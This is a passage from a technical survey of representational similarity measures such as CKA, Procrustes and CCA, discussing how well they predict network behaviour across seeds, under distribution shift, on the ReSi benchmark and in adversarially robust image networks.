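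Roughly 745 of the layer's 768 components had to be removed before the CKA score between the original and altered representations fell to the level seen between networks trained from different seeds. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing, whereas changing the seed had only a weak effect on probe accuracy. The same CKA score can therefore describe two representations with nearly equal probe accuracy, or two whose accuracy differs by 17 points.

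Projection-weighted CCA did best on this test but poorly on another. When Ding and colleagues used it to compare two BERT models with different random seeds, it gave a larger distance between their seventh layers than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. A measure this sensitive to the seed gives many false alarms.

To measure this trade-off, they took ten BERTs with different seeds and made 14 versions of each, with more and more components deleted. They then checked whether versions further from the most accurate one also had a larger accuracy gap. The rank correlation was 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. When they compared different layers of the ten networks instead, it was 0.91 for CKA, 0.89 for Procrustes and 0.83 for projection-weighted CCA. These correlations overstate how well all three measures work, because deleting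 more components both increases the distance and lowers the accuracy. Even so, only Procrustes was close to the best on both tests.

Ding and colleagues explain this with a simplified case in which two representations have the same principal directions but different standard deviations, $a_i$ and $b_i$, along them. The Procrustes distance is then proportional to $\sum_i(a_i-b_i)^2$, so a difference of a given size counts equally in a large component and a small one. CKA depends on the products $a_i^2b_i^2$, so the largest components dominate. CCA ignores the standard deviations.

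Requiring a CKA very close to 1 would not solve the problem. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares synthetic data with five sets of brain recordings. It tests how high the similarity score must be before a decoder trained on the synthetic data can extract 90% of the task information in the recordings. The required score differed widely between similarity measures, even for the same recordings, and a CKA near 1 did not guarantee that the synthetic data contained the task information. A cut-off that works for one measure on one dataset therefore can't be assumed to work for others.

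### Changing the score while keeping the accuracy

Deleting components makes a network less capable but barely changes its CKA. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) instead changed CKA greatly while keeping performance almost constant.

Their main theorem concerns moving some of the points in a representation. Take a centred representation, leave a share $\rho$ of its points in place, and shift all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, the linear CKA between the original and the shifted version approaches

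$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the points left in place, the average is over all the original points, and $D$ is roughly the number of dimensions the activations spread over. The limit does not depend on the distance or direction of the shift. After a very large shift, the inner product of two rows depends almost entirely on whether each input moved, so CKA compares the original similarity table with one that contains little except which inputs moved.

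The formula also holds if $\rho$ and the mean refer to the moved points instead, so it covers a single outlier. With 10,000 inputs, an outlier originally at an average distance from the centre, and $D = 25$, CKA falls to 5/9,999, or about 0.0005, although the other 9,999 points have not moved.

The shift does not affect the output if it is perpendicular to the weight vectors of the next layer, because that layer's weighted sums stay the same. Davari and colleagues tested a case of this kind using representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images from the last hidden layer of an image network. They fitted a linear classifier that was right about 91% of the time, then shifted the representations of a group of images in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted representations quickly dropped to 0, but a single linear classifier could still label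 both with over 90% accuracy. Shifting the representation of one image had the same effect on CKA but required a much longer shift.

Mean CCA would barely change under such a shift. The activations change along only one direction, so in a layer with *p* independent directions, at least *p* − 1 of the correlations stay at 1. The Procrustes distance would change a lot, as CKA does, because a large shift dominates the normalised matrix.

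In these examples, CKA is low even though behaviour is the same. High CKA can also be misleading if two networks share a shift. When the same few inputs lie far from all the others in both representations, both similarity tables mostly reflect which inputs those are. CKA then approaches 1 however differently the networks represent everything else. This can happen without any manipulation. Davari and colleagues cite a finding by Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith that a few dominant data points caused the high CKA between the later layers of very large networks.

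Davari and colleagues also retrained whole networks to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted. They started from a network with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and computed the CKA between every pair of its layers. They then trained it further to minimise

$$L_{\text{outputs}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij}-T_{ij}\right)$$

The first term penalises any departure from the original network's outputs. In the second, $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$, and $T_{ij}$ is its target value. During training, $\lambda$ was lowered whenever accuracy fell too far below the original network's, which shifted the emphasis back to matching the original outputs.

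| Change to the CKA between layers | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 66.0% |
| Raised between the first and last layers | 85.4% | 65.7% |
| Raised between all layers | 85.5% | 66.0% |
| Lowered between all layers | 85.4% | 65.5% |

The researchers could even make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword while losing at most 0.6 points of accuracy. The training objective did not specify how the network should reach the target scores. In the last hidden layer of a network whose scores they had raised, they found that part of a single class had moved far from all the other images, much as in the theorem.

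In a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the manipulation sometimes reduced accuracy more. Lowering CKA between all layers reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 85.2%, while raising CKA reduced it by less than half a percentage point.

This experiment has two limits as evidence about behaviour. First, the scores compare layers within one network, whereas the inference in question is about two networks. Second, Davari and colleagues report accuracy, so the altered network might differ from the original on more individual images than the half-point gap suggests, although the first term of the objective makes this less likely.

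Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and many applications may never encounter the transformations they studied. They advise the most caution when nobody knows or controls how a model was produced, as with many models downloaded from the internet. They also recommend using several measures together. That would help with the shifted class, where CKA and CCA disagree sharply.

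High CKA can also be uninformative in ordinary networks. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels for the same images, and one with no training. CKA between their early layers was high, but the filters in those layers looked completely different, and the layers were not equally useful for classifying images when tested with linear probes.

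### What deep linear networks leave free

Davari and colleagues found some ways to change a representation without changing the output. For linear networks with one hidden layer, the full set of solutions that Braun and colleagues derived covers all of them. In any such solution, the hidden activations for a training input $u$ have the form

$$z=Q\sqrt{S}\,V^\top u+\Gamma P u$$

In the first term, $V^\top u$ picks out the input directions relevant to the task, $S$ weights them by their importance to the task, and $Q$ places them in the hidden layer. $Q$ can be any matrix that keeps these directions distinct. In the second term, $P$ picks out directions that vary in the training data but are irrelevant to the task, and $\Gamma$ places them in the hidden layer in almost any way that still allows the readout to cancel them.

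The second term can be arbitrarily large, and when it is large enough, it dominates the similarity table. Two networks that solve different tasks could therefore get a CKA close to 1 because they share a large amount of input information that neither task needs.

Braun and colleagues simulated how this affects common comparisons of representations. They moved networks at random through the set of solutions, changing their weights but not their outputs on the training data. Some networks could carry irrelevant information, while others had to keep either their weights, or their activations and readout weights, as small as possible.

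Linear predictivity was slightly higher on average when the two networks computed the same function, but the type of solution mattered more. Unconstrained networks predicted the activations of other networks well even when the functions differed, because they retained more of the input. Predictions were worst when constrained networks were used to predict unconstrained ones, even when both computed the same function. RSA scores were stable between constrained networks but fluctuated unpredictably when either network was unconstrained, although no output had changed.

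Whether this matters in practice depends on which solutions training finds. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the training equations for the same kind of network, assuming nearly uncorrelated inputs. They found that $Q$ is close to a rotation if the starting weights are small, so two networks trained this way on the same data should end up with nearly the same similarity table. Braun and colleagues likewise note that gradient descent may favour solutions with small weights, so their result does not show how often ordinary training produces networks with the same function but different representations.

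Even with the smallest possible weights, the table does not determine the whole function. A linear network's function can be written as $USV^\top$, where $U$ assigns outputs to the distinctions the network makes between inputs. The table depends on $S$ and $V$ but not on $U$, so two networks could have identical tables and give opposite answers, for instance if one learned the labels "cat" and "dog" the wrong way round.

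Nonlinear networks also have this freedom, although nobody has derived their full set of solutions. Braun and colleagues list several changes that leave a network's function intact. One is to add a nuisance unit, which has arbitrary incoming weights and no effect on the next layer. If two unrelated networks get the same nuisance unit and its activations are large enough, their CKA approaches 1 and neither network's output changes. In experiments on handwritten digits, networks with nuisance units were just as accurate on new images, but adding noise to the weights reduced their accuracy faster.

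Lampinen and colleagues give an extreme example from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get the right answer in encrypted form. To anyone without the key, the intermediate values look like noise, so comparing them would show almost nothing about the calculation.

### A premise strong enough for a guarantee

The guarantee that Almudévar and Ortega prove for every task rests on the premise, mentioned earlier, that neither representation contains information about the input that the other lacks. For representations $X$ and $Y$, this means

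$$I(\text{input};\,Y\mid X)=I(\text{input};\,X\mid Y)=0$$

The first quantity is the information about the input that $Y$ adds to $X$, and the second is the information that $X$ adds to $Y$. If $Y$ adds no information about the input, it also adds none about a label that depends only on the input. The same holds with $X$ and $Y$ swapped.

In this form the premise can be too easy to satisfy. Any layer that gives different activations to different inputs contains, in principle, enough information to identify the input. If an untrained network and a well-trained one both have such a layer, they count as similar, because an unlimited readout could recover the input from either. The theorem then holds but has little practical value.

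Almudévar and Ortega therefore add a version that limits what a readout can do. They choose a family of permitted maps, such as all linear maps, and call two representations similar if a map $\psi$ in the family turns $X$ exactly into $Y$ and another turns $Y$ exactly into $X$. If $h$ is the second network's readout, then

$$h(\psi(X))=h(Y)$$

so the first network can produce exactly the second network's outputs by passing its activations through $\psi$ and then $h$.

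For this to hold, the networks must be deterministic, the label must depend only on the input, and applying two permitted maps in a row must give another permitted map. Most importantly, reconstruction must be perfect in both directions. Even then, the conclusion is about what the first network could do with the second network's readout, not with its own.

CKA meets the central condition only when it is exactly 1. One representation is then a rotated and rescaled copy of the other on the inputs tested, so perfect maps exist in both directions. Even at 0.99995, there may be no map from B to A. In the two-feature example, B can be reconstructed perfectly from A, but B contains no information about A's second feature. CKA is also symmetric, so it can't show which network lacks information.

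The score that Almudévar and Ortega propose takes direction into account, but it has a similar weakness whenever it is below 1. They calculate the share of each representation's variance that the best permitted map can reconstruct from the other, and use the lower of the two shares. In the example, A accounts for all of B's variance and B accounts for 100/101 of A's, so the score is 0.99 even though B lacks the second feature entirely.

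How much an imperfect reconstruction matters depends on the readout. If a linear readout has the weight vector $w$, then

$$\text{mean squared output error}\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert^2\times\text{mean squared reconstruction error}$$

A readout that uses only A's second feature, with a weight of 1, reaches this limit exactly. The reconstruction error is 1, which is the whole variance of the signal the readout uses. A similarity score near 1 therefore guarantees similar outputs only if the readout does not rely heavily on the missing part.

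In practice the guarantee may degrade gradually. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. For each pair, they fed one network's activations into the other's readout through a small trained layer, and counted a success if the result reached 95% of the second network's own accuracy. The share of successes approached 100% as their similarity score approached 1. Many pairs with low scores also succeeded, because the readout needs only the information relevant to the task. In the fully connected networks they tested, CKA closely tracked a version of their score that permits only rotation and scaling ($R^2=0.94$). They therefore call CKA an empirical proxy, but claim no theoretical guarantee for it. All the networks were trained on labels, and they compared only networks of the same broad type.

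*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves a limit on how far explanations of two networks' workings can differ. The limit depends on the error left after the best linear reconstruction of each representation from the other, so the result allows for imperfect reconstruction. It concerns explanations more than outputs, but it too relies on reconstruction in both directions.

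A weaker premise may be enough when the task is known. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations are equally informative about detailed labels, they are equally informative about any broader labels made by merging them. For example, if two networks' representations are equally informative about 100 kinds of object, they are also equally informative about the 20 groups those kinds belong to, even if they differ in what they encode about the rest of the image.

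Harvey and colleagues suggest using their comparison of readouts on a single chosen task, instead of averaging it over many random tasks as CKA does. On a task that depends only on the second feature, A and B score 0. Harvey and colleagues also consider the task on which two networks agree least, but that minimum is of little use as a score. With centred activations it is never above 0, even when a network is compared with itself, because a linear readout without a constant term cannot produce the same non-zero answer for every input.

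Ding and colleagues object to relying on chosen tasks alone, because a few probes may not reveal every difference between two representations. They found that networks with similar probe accuracy on data like the training set often differed widely in accuracy on data unlike it.

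## Networks trained alike that differ under distribution shift

Networks that differ only in their random seed usually perform almost equally well on data like their training data, but can perform very differently on other data. They are a hard test for similarity scores because they share an architecture, training data and objective, so a score can't predict differences in their behaviour just by reflecting what kind of network is being compared. If representations of ordinary inputs predicted how such networks behave under distribution shift, researchers could find the fragile ones without collecting shifted data.

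### One hundred BERTs and a test of syntax

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to classify sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset as entailment (the first sentence implies the second), contradiction or neutral. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

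On new MNLI pairs, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also made similar mistakes. On average, two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, every network got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the networks on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that tests whether a network relies on simple rules of thumb. One such rule is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The rule fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs where it gives the wrong answer, the networks' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%, where guessing would give 50%. Among these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% when the subject and object were swapped, as in the example, and no network scored above 4% when the first sentence was passive.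 On pairs where the rule gives the right answer, every network scored at least 93%. So all the networks relied on the rule to some extent, but how much they did depended heavily on the seed.

Other kinds of robustness can vary even more. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change to the input alters the network's answer. Across ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8 percentage points, and the best and worst networks differed by 83 points. For comparison, the paper cites a study of 50 ResNet-50s whose ordinary accuracy on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1 points and differed by at most 0.5 points.

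McCoy and colleagues think that many different solutions fit the MNLI training data equally well, and that the seed determines which one a network reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They grouped the 100 networks by whether a path of low training loss connects their weights, and got essentially the same two groups as sorting by HANS accuracy gives.

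### Predicting HANS accuracy from ordinary sentences

Ding and colleagues used the same 100 networks to test whether representations of MNLI sentences reveal which networks will fail on HANS. For each of BERT's 12 layers, they followed four steps:

1. Run ordinary MNLI sentences through every network and record the layer's activations.
2. Choose as the reference, $A$, the network with the highest accuracy $f$ on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule fails.
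3. For every network $B$, compute the distance $d(A,B)$ between the two representations and the accuracy gap $|f(A)-f(B)|$.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps.

A correlation of 1 would mean that networks further from the best one always do worse on HANS, and a correlation of 0 would mean that distance does not predict accuracy. Ding and colleagues chose the best network as the reference because poor networks may be poor in different ways, so two of them can be far apart and still have equal accuracy. This choice requires someone to have already tested the networks on HANS, or at least to know of one that does well.

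They repeated the procedure with two other sets of networks and other shifts. The first was 100 smaller BERTs, made by combining ten pretraining seeds with ten seeds for fine-tuning (the later training on MNLI). They measured the behaviour of these networks by accuracy on two "stress tests", one with sentences altered by antonyms and one that requires reasoning about numbers. The second was 100 small image networks, called ResNet-14s, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. For these, they measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. The table gives rank correlations averaged over layers and, for the image networks, also over corruptions.

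| Networks | Behaviour under shift | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 BERTs with the same pretraining | HANS, word-overlap rule fails | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 100 smaller BERTs, ten pretraining seeds | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same smaller BERTs | Number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 ResNet-14s | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | Not computed |

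The HANS result supports inferring behaviour from representations. The networks have nearly the same MNLI accuracy, yet their representations of MNLI sentences help predict how well they will do on HANS. The prediction is far from precise, since even a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in rank.

The result also depends on the layer. For CKA, the correlation was 0.66 at layer 7 but only 0.19 at layer 12, the last layer. It fell less for Procrustes, from 0.65 to 0.47, and for projection-weighted CCA, from 0.65 to 0.57. CKA probably fell most because training on MNLI makes the three labels the main source of variation in the last layer, and the networks mostly predict the same labels. The main source of variation dominates CKA, so CKA would be less sensitive to smaller differences in how the networks process syntax. Ding and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

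### Why the other predictions failed

Ding and colleagues suggest that the correlations were lower on the other tests because accuracy varied less between networks. Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so a small spread is a problem only if chance in the test set obscures the true order of the networks. If measured accuracy is true accuracy plus independent noise, even a perfect predictor of true accuracy can't have a correlation with measured accuracy above

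$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of true accuracy}}{\text{standard deviation of measured accuracy}}$$

This ceiling can be low. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. For the base size, measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21, so the ceiling is about 0.26. For the large size, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08, which give a ceiling of 0.93.

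Noise was hardly a problem on HANS. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points between networks, and even with only 1,000 test pairs, chance would contribute at most about 1.4 points. Noise would therefore limit the highest possible correlation only to about 0.99. If the stress tests were as noisy as MRPC is for the base model, correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 would be close to the best possible, but we can't tell from the published correlations whether they were. Ding and colleagues say that accuracy on the stress tests and the corrupted images varied significantly between networks.

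One way to settle this would be to check whether the networks rank in the same order on two separate test sets. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites a case in which the correlation between seeds' accuracies on two test sets was only 3.1%. For certified robustness, its own comparisons gave correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%. Without a similar check for the stress tests and corrupted images, the small spread could still explain the failures.

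Ding and colleagues also suggest that it is harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds at the same time. The table is consistent with this, since the prediction worked only for networks that started from the same pretrained weights, where any distance between them came from fine-tuning. Different pretraining seeds add differences that may have little to do with the behaviour being predicted. The ResNet-14s had no common starting point either.

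For example, Nielsen and colleagues trained image networks with only two units in the last hidden layer, so each class formed a cluster in a plane. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another, trained on the same data, they lay between the cars and the horses. The two networks performed similarly, but most similarity measures would count the new arrangement as a difference. Computing the correlation separately within each group of ten smaller BERTs that share a pretraining seed would show how much such differences matter.

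The choice of inputs may also have contributed. Some MNLI pairs test syntax much as HANS does. Among the pairs that all 100 networks got wrong, McCoy and colleagues found some with many shared words but no entailment. Differences in how networks handle syntax could therefore appear in their representations of MNLI sentences. Clean photographs contain no artificial fog or static, so differences in how networks handle such corruption may not appear until the images are corrupted.

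The results for individual corruptions don't suggest that the measures work for some corruptions and fail for others. For Procrustes, the correlations ranged from −0.23 for altered contrast to 0.17 for shot noise, a kind of static. Their standard deviation was about 0.10, as expected from 100 networks if distance and accuracy were unrelated.

### ReSi: 24 measures on the same tests

In their 2023 survey, Klabunde and colleagues noted that little work had examined the link between representational and functional similarity. The few comparisons also favoured different measures. In one, RTD, which is based on the topology of representations, tracked differences in output better than CKA. In another, GULP, which compares the predictions of linear regressions fitted to the two representations, did better than CKA and CCA. The researchers who proposed RTD and GULP ran these tests themselves.

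Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, built a common benchmark, published at a conference in 2025. It applies 24 measures to 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). It has six tests:

- **Accuracy difference.** For ten networks that differ only in their seed, do more similar pairs have closer accuracy?
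- **Output difference.** For the same networks, do more similar pairs give more similar answers? This test uses both the share of inputs on which two networks choose different labels and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much their class probabilities differ.
- **Random labels.** Does the measure separate networks trained on correct labels from networks that had to memorise random ones?
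- **Shortcuts.** Does it separate networks that rely on an artificial clue to different degrees?
- **Augmentation.** Does it separate networks trained on inputs altered to different degrees?
- **Layer order.** Within one network, are layers that are close together more similar than layers that are far apart?

The final test compares several layers, and all the others use only the last hidden layer. In the tests on random labels, shortcuts and augmentation, Klabunde and colleagues train five networks per group and rank all pairs from most to least similar. The score is 1 if every pair from the same group ranks above every mixed pair. A random order scores roughly the share of same-group pairs, which is 0.29 (30 of 105) for three groups and 0.44 (20 of 45) for two.

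The table shows five of the 24 measures for two of the networks. ResNet18 is an image network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and BERT classifies film-review sentences as positive or negative, a task called SST2. The Jaccard measure is a form of nearest-neighbour similarity that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists. The figures for accuracy, output and layer order are rank correlations, where higher is better and 0 is expected by chance. The output rows use the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

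| Test | Network | CKA | Procrustes | Projection-weighted CCA | RSA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | ResNet18 | 0.36 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| | BERT | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.33 | −0.23 | 0.17 |
| Output difference | ResNet18 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| | BERT | 0.48 | 0.40 | −0.32 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Random labels | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
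| | BERT | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Shortcuts | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | BERT | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Augmentation | ResNet18 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| | BERT | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Layer order | ResNet18 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| | BERT | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Differences in accuracy were the hardest to predict. CKA's correlation of 0.36 for ResNet18 was the highest of all 24 measures, but on the same images its correlations for the six other vision architectures ranged from −0.26 to 0.16, and its average over all seven was about 0.01. The differences in accuracy between seeds are small, and chance in the test set may account for much of them. Comparisons across architectures, like those of the 64 vision models, include much larger differences.

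Output differences were sometimes easier to predict than accuracy differences. For BERT, CKA had a correlation of −0.06 with accuracy differences and 0.48 with output differences. One reason may be that equally accurate networks can fail on different sentences.

RTD and GULP lost their advantage over CKA. For the ResNet18 networks, the correlation with output differences was −0.18 for RTD, 0.07 for GULP and 0.30 for CKA.

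ReSi's results also provide a rough check on the suggestion that different pretraining seeds hide the relationship. The benchmark's BERTs came from different pretraining seeds, while all copies of ALBERT, a variant of BERT, came from one pretrained model, as did all copies of SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. On the film reviews, CKA's correlation with accuracy differences was −0.06 for BERT, 0.66 for ALBERT and 0.48 for SmolLM2, which is consistent with the suggestion. On MNLI, however, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.18, 0.17 and 0.22. Sharing a pretrained model may therefore help CKA predict accuracy differences on some tasks, but it is not enough on its own.

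### Detecting shortcuts and augmentation

For the shortcut test on images, Klabunde and colleagues assigned each class its own colour and added a small coloured dot at a random place in each training image. The dot always had the colour of the correct class for one group of networks, had it in 75% of the images for another, and had a random colour for a third. They then tested all the networks on images with randomly coloured dots. Networks that had learned to rely on the dot lost accuracy, which confirmed that the groups behaved differently. The researchers dropped two other groups, trained with 25% and 50% correct dots, because their accuracies were too close to those of other groups.

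CKA separated the three ResNet18 groups perfectly, as did many other measures. The task was easier than the one Ding and colleagues set because it used representations computed on the images with random dots, so the inputs already contained the shift that made the networks behave differently. A network that relies on the dot will tend to group these images by dot colour, while one that ignores the dot will group them by content. The test shows that a measure can detect reliance on a shortcut once the inputs expose it, but not that it could do so from images where the dot still matched the class.

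For BERT, the shortcut was a special word at the start of each sentence that indicated the label. In the three groups, this word was correct for 55.8%, 88.9% and 100% of the training sentences. The lowest figure is the share of the more common label rather than 0%, because with only two labels, a word that was always wrong would have revealed the answer as well as one that was always right. The groups' accuracies were clearly separated, but CKA scored only 0.38, not far above the 0.29 expected by chance. Its score fell to 0.27 when Klabunde and colleagues averaged the representation over all the words of a sentence.

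CKA did better on the other two language models than on BERT. It scored 0.87 on the film reviews and 0.94 on MNLI with SmolLM2, and 0.58 and 0.63 with ALBERT. BERT was the only one of the three whose copies came from different pretraining seeds, which may again have added differences unrelated to the shortcut. But CKA still scored well on the ResNet18s, which started from different random weights, so a strong enough effect of the shortcut can outweigh the effect of the seed. The language models also differ in size and architecture, which may explain part of the gap.

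The augmentation test comes closer to predicting behaviour under shift from representations of ordinary inputs. Klabunde and colleagues trained image networks with three levels of random noise added to the images, then computed their representations on clean test images. For ResNet18, RSA scored 0.98 and CKA scored 0.90, so the training clearly changed how the networks represented clean images. For BERT, they replaced, deleted, swapped and inserted words, and CKA and RSA both scored 0.61, compared with 0.44 expected by chance for two groups.

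It is less clear that these scores reflect robustness. Training with more noise also lowered accuracy on clean images, and Klabunde and colleagues kept only groups whose clean accuracies were well apart, which excluded two vision transformers. A measure could therefore separate the groups by detecting whatever lowered clean accuracy. Showing that it tracks robustness would require comparing its scores with the networks' accuracy on noisy images. Even if a measure separated the groups perfectly, one would need a network of known behaviour to tell which group was more robust, just as Ding and colleagues needed a reference network.

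No similarity measure did best in every domain. When Klabunde and colleagues combined the results of all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The Jaccard measure was best overall for vision, and Procrustes was consistently in the top half. A measure could also do very well on one test and poorly on another with the same network. With GraphSAGE, a network for graph data, GULP ordered the layers perfectly but scored only 0.43 on the shortcut test, where CKA and Procrustes scored 1.00.

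Small preprocessing choices also affected the results. On ReSi's random-label test with BERT, the usual version of Procrustes, which first scales the two matrices to the same overall size, scored 0.49. A version without this scaling scored 0.86. The overall size of the activations, which scaling removes, evidently helped to show whether a network had memorised random labels.

Klabunde and colleagues advise choosing a measure for the task at hand, but their benchmark, ReSi, is a limited guide to behaviour under shift. It relies on the last hidden layer, because the predictions come directly from it and the researchers could check what the networks had learned. CKA performed worst on that layer in the HANS experiment. ReSi's tests of accuracy and output differences also use ordinary test data, so they don't show whether a measure can predict which networks will fail on other data. More recent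 work that relies on these tests has the same limitation. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which proposes comparing representations through diffusion geometry, uses them with networks that differ only in their seed. Good results there would show that the method tracks differences on a fixed evaluation set, which is easier than the task Ding and colleagues set with HANS and the stress tests.

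## Adversarially robust networks: closer representations, diverging predictions

Huh and colleagues argued that networks converge because each additional task rules out some of the representations they could learn. Requiring a network to resist adversarial attacks should also rule out many representations, so networks trained this way should be especially alike. Researchers can also increase the required robustness in steps and check at each step whether predictions converge along with representations.

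### Training against attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on the training images. Adversarial training reduces its errors on the most damaging small alteration of each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ is a training image with label $y$, $\delta$ is the change to the image, and the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the output is. Each training step first searches for the change no larger than $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and a larger $\varepsilon$ produces a network that withstands larger changes.

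Two limits on the size of a change are common. The $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately, while the $L_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ limit of 3 allows every value in a 224 × 224 colour image to change by about 0.8% of its range. On the 32 × 32 images of CIFAR-10, a limit of 1 allows 1.8%, so the same $L_2$ limit $\varepsilon$ is a harsher test on small images.

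Training a network to be robust lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and with robust training, using an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255 for the attacks. The ordinary network labelled 94.9% of unaltered test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The robust network labelled 87.6% of the unaltered images and 44.2% of the attacked ones correctly.

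### Image inversion and the claim of convergence

In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) reported that networks with different architectures become more similar as they become more robust. They concluded that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations. In a walkthrough of the work, *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, Jones (2022) called this a modified universality hypothesis. The original hypothesis holds that different networks learn the same features from their data, and the modified version says that this happens under a strong enough constraint, such as robustness. If this is right, studying one robust network could tell researchers a lot about other robust networks.

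Jones and colleagues also argued that the usual scores overstate similarity, because features that occur together in photographs are hard to tell apart. Suppose one network has a unit that detects cat ears and another has a unit that detects cat tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two units are active for the same images and CKA is high, although the networks rely on different features. Image inversion, a technique from earlier work on robust features, separates the two:

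1. Pick a target image, such as a cat, and a random seed image from a different class, such as a toucan.
2. Run the target $t$ through the first network and record its activations at the last hidden layer, $f(t)$.
3. Starting from the seed, change the pixels of the image $s$ in small steps to minimise $\lVert f(s)-f(t)\rVert/\lVert f(t)\rVert$. Jones's code takes 2,000 steps and keeps the best image it finds.
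4. Repeat this for many pairs of images. The result is a set of inverted images specific to the first network.
5. Run the inverted images through both networks and compute the similarity of their representations.

If the first network detects only tails, adding ears to the toucan would not bring its activations closer to the cat's, so the search adds only a tail. When the seed is a cat and the target is a toucan, the search removes the tail and leaves the ears. The tail in an inverted image therefore depends on the target, and the ears depend on the seed, which was chosen at random.

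If each network has only the one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units. It is 1 on photographs in which every cat shows both ears and tail. With 1,000 equally common classes, the correlation on inverted images is −1/999, because seed and target never belong to the same class, and CKA is about one in a million. The result depends on the starting image because many images produce the same activations as the target, including the target itself, which has both features. A search that starts from the toucan and moves in small steps ends at an image that still has most of the toucan in it.

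Jones compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet and reports an average CKA of 0.67 on ordinary images, but much lower scores on inverted images. Robust training raised the scores.

Part of that rise may come from the method. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) shows that images inverted through ordinary networks look almost exactly like the seed. A barely visible change can give an ordinary network the activations of a different class, the weakness that adversarial attacks exploit. A second network may hardly respond to that change, so it still represents the image as a toucan and the similarity score is low. A robust network's activations don't change so easily, so the search has to add visible parts of the target. In one example, it added the fins and texture of a fish but not the dark background. Other networks are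 more likely to respond to changes of that size, whether or not they have learned the same representation.

### The same idea on CIFAR-10

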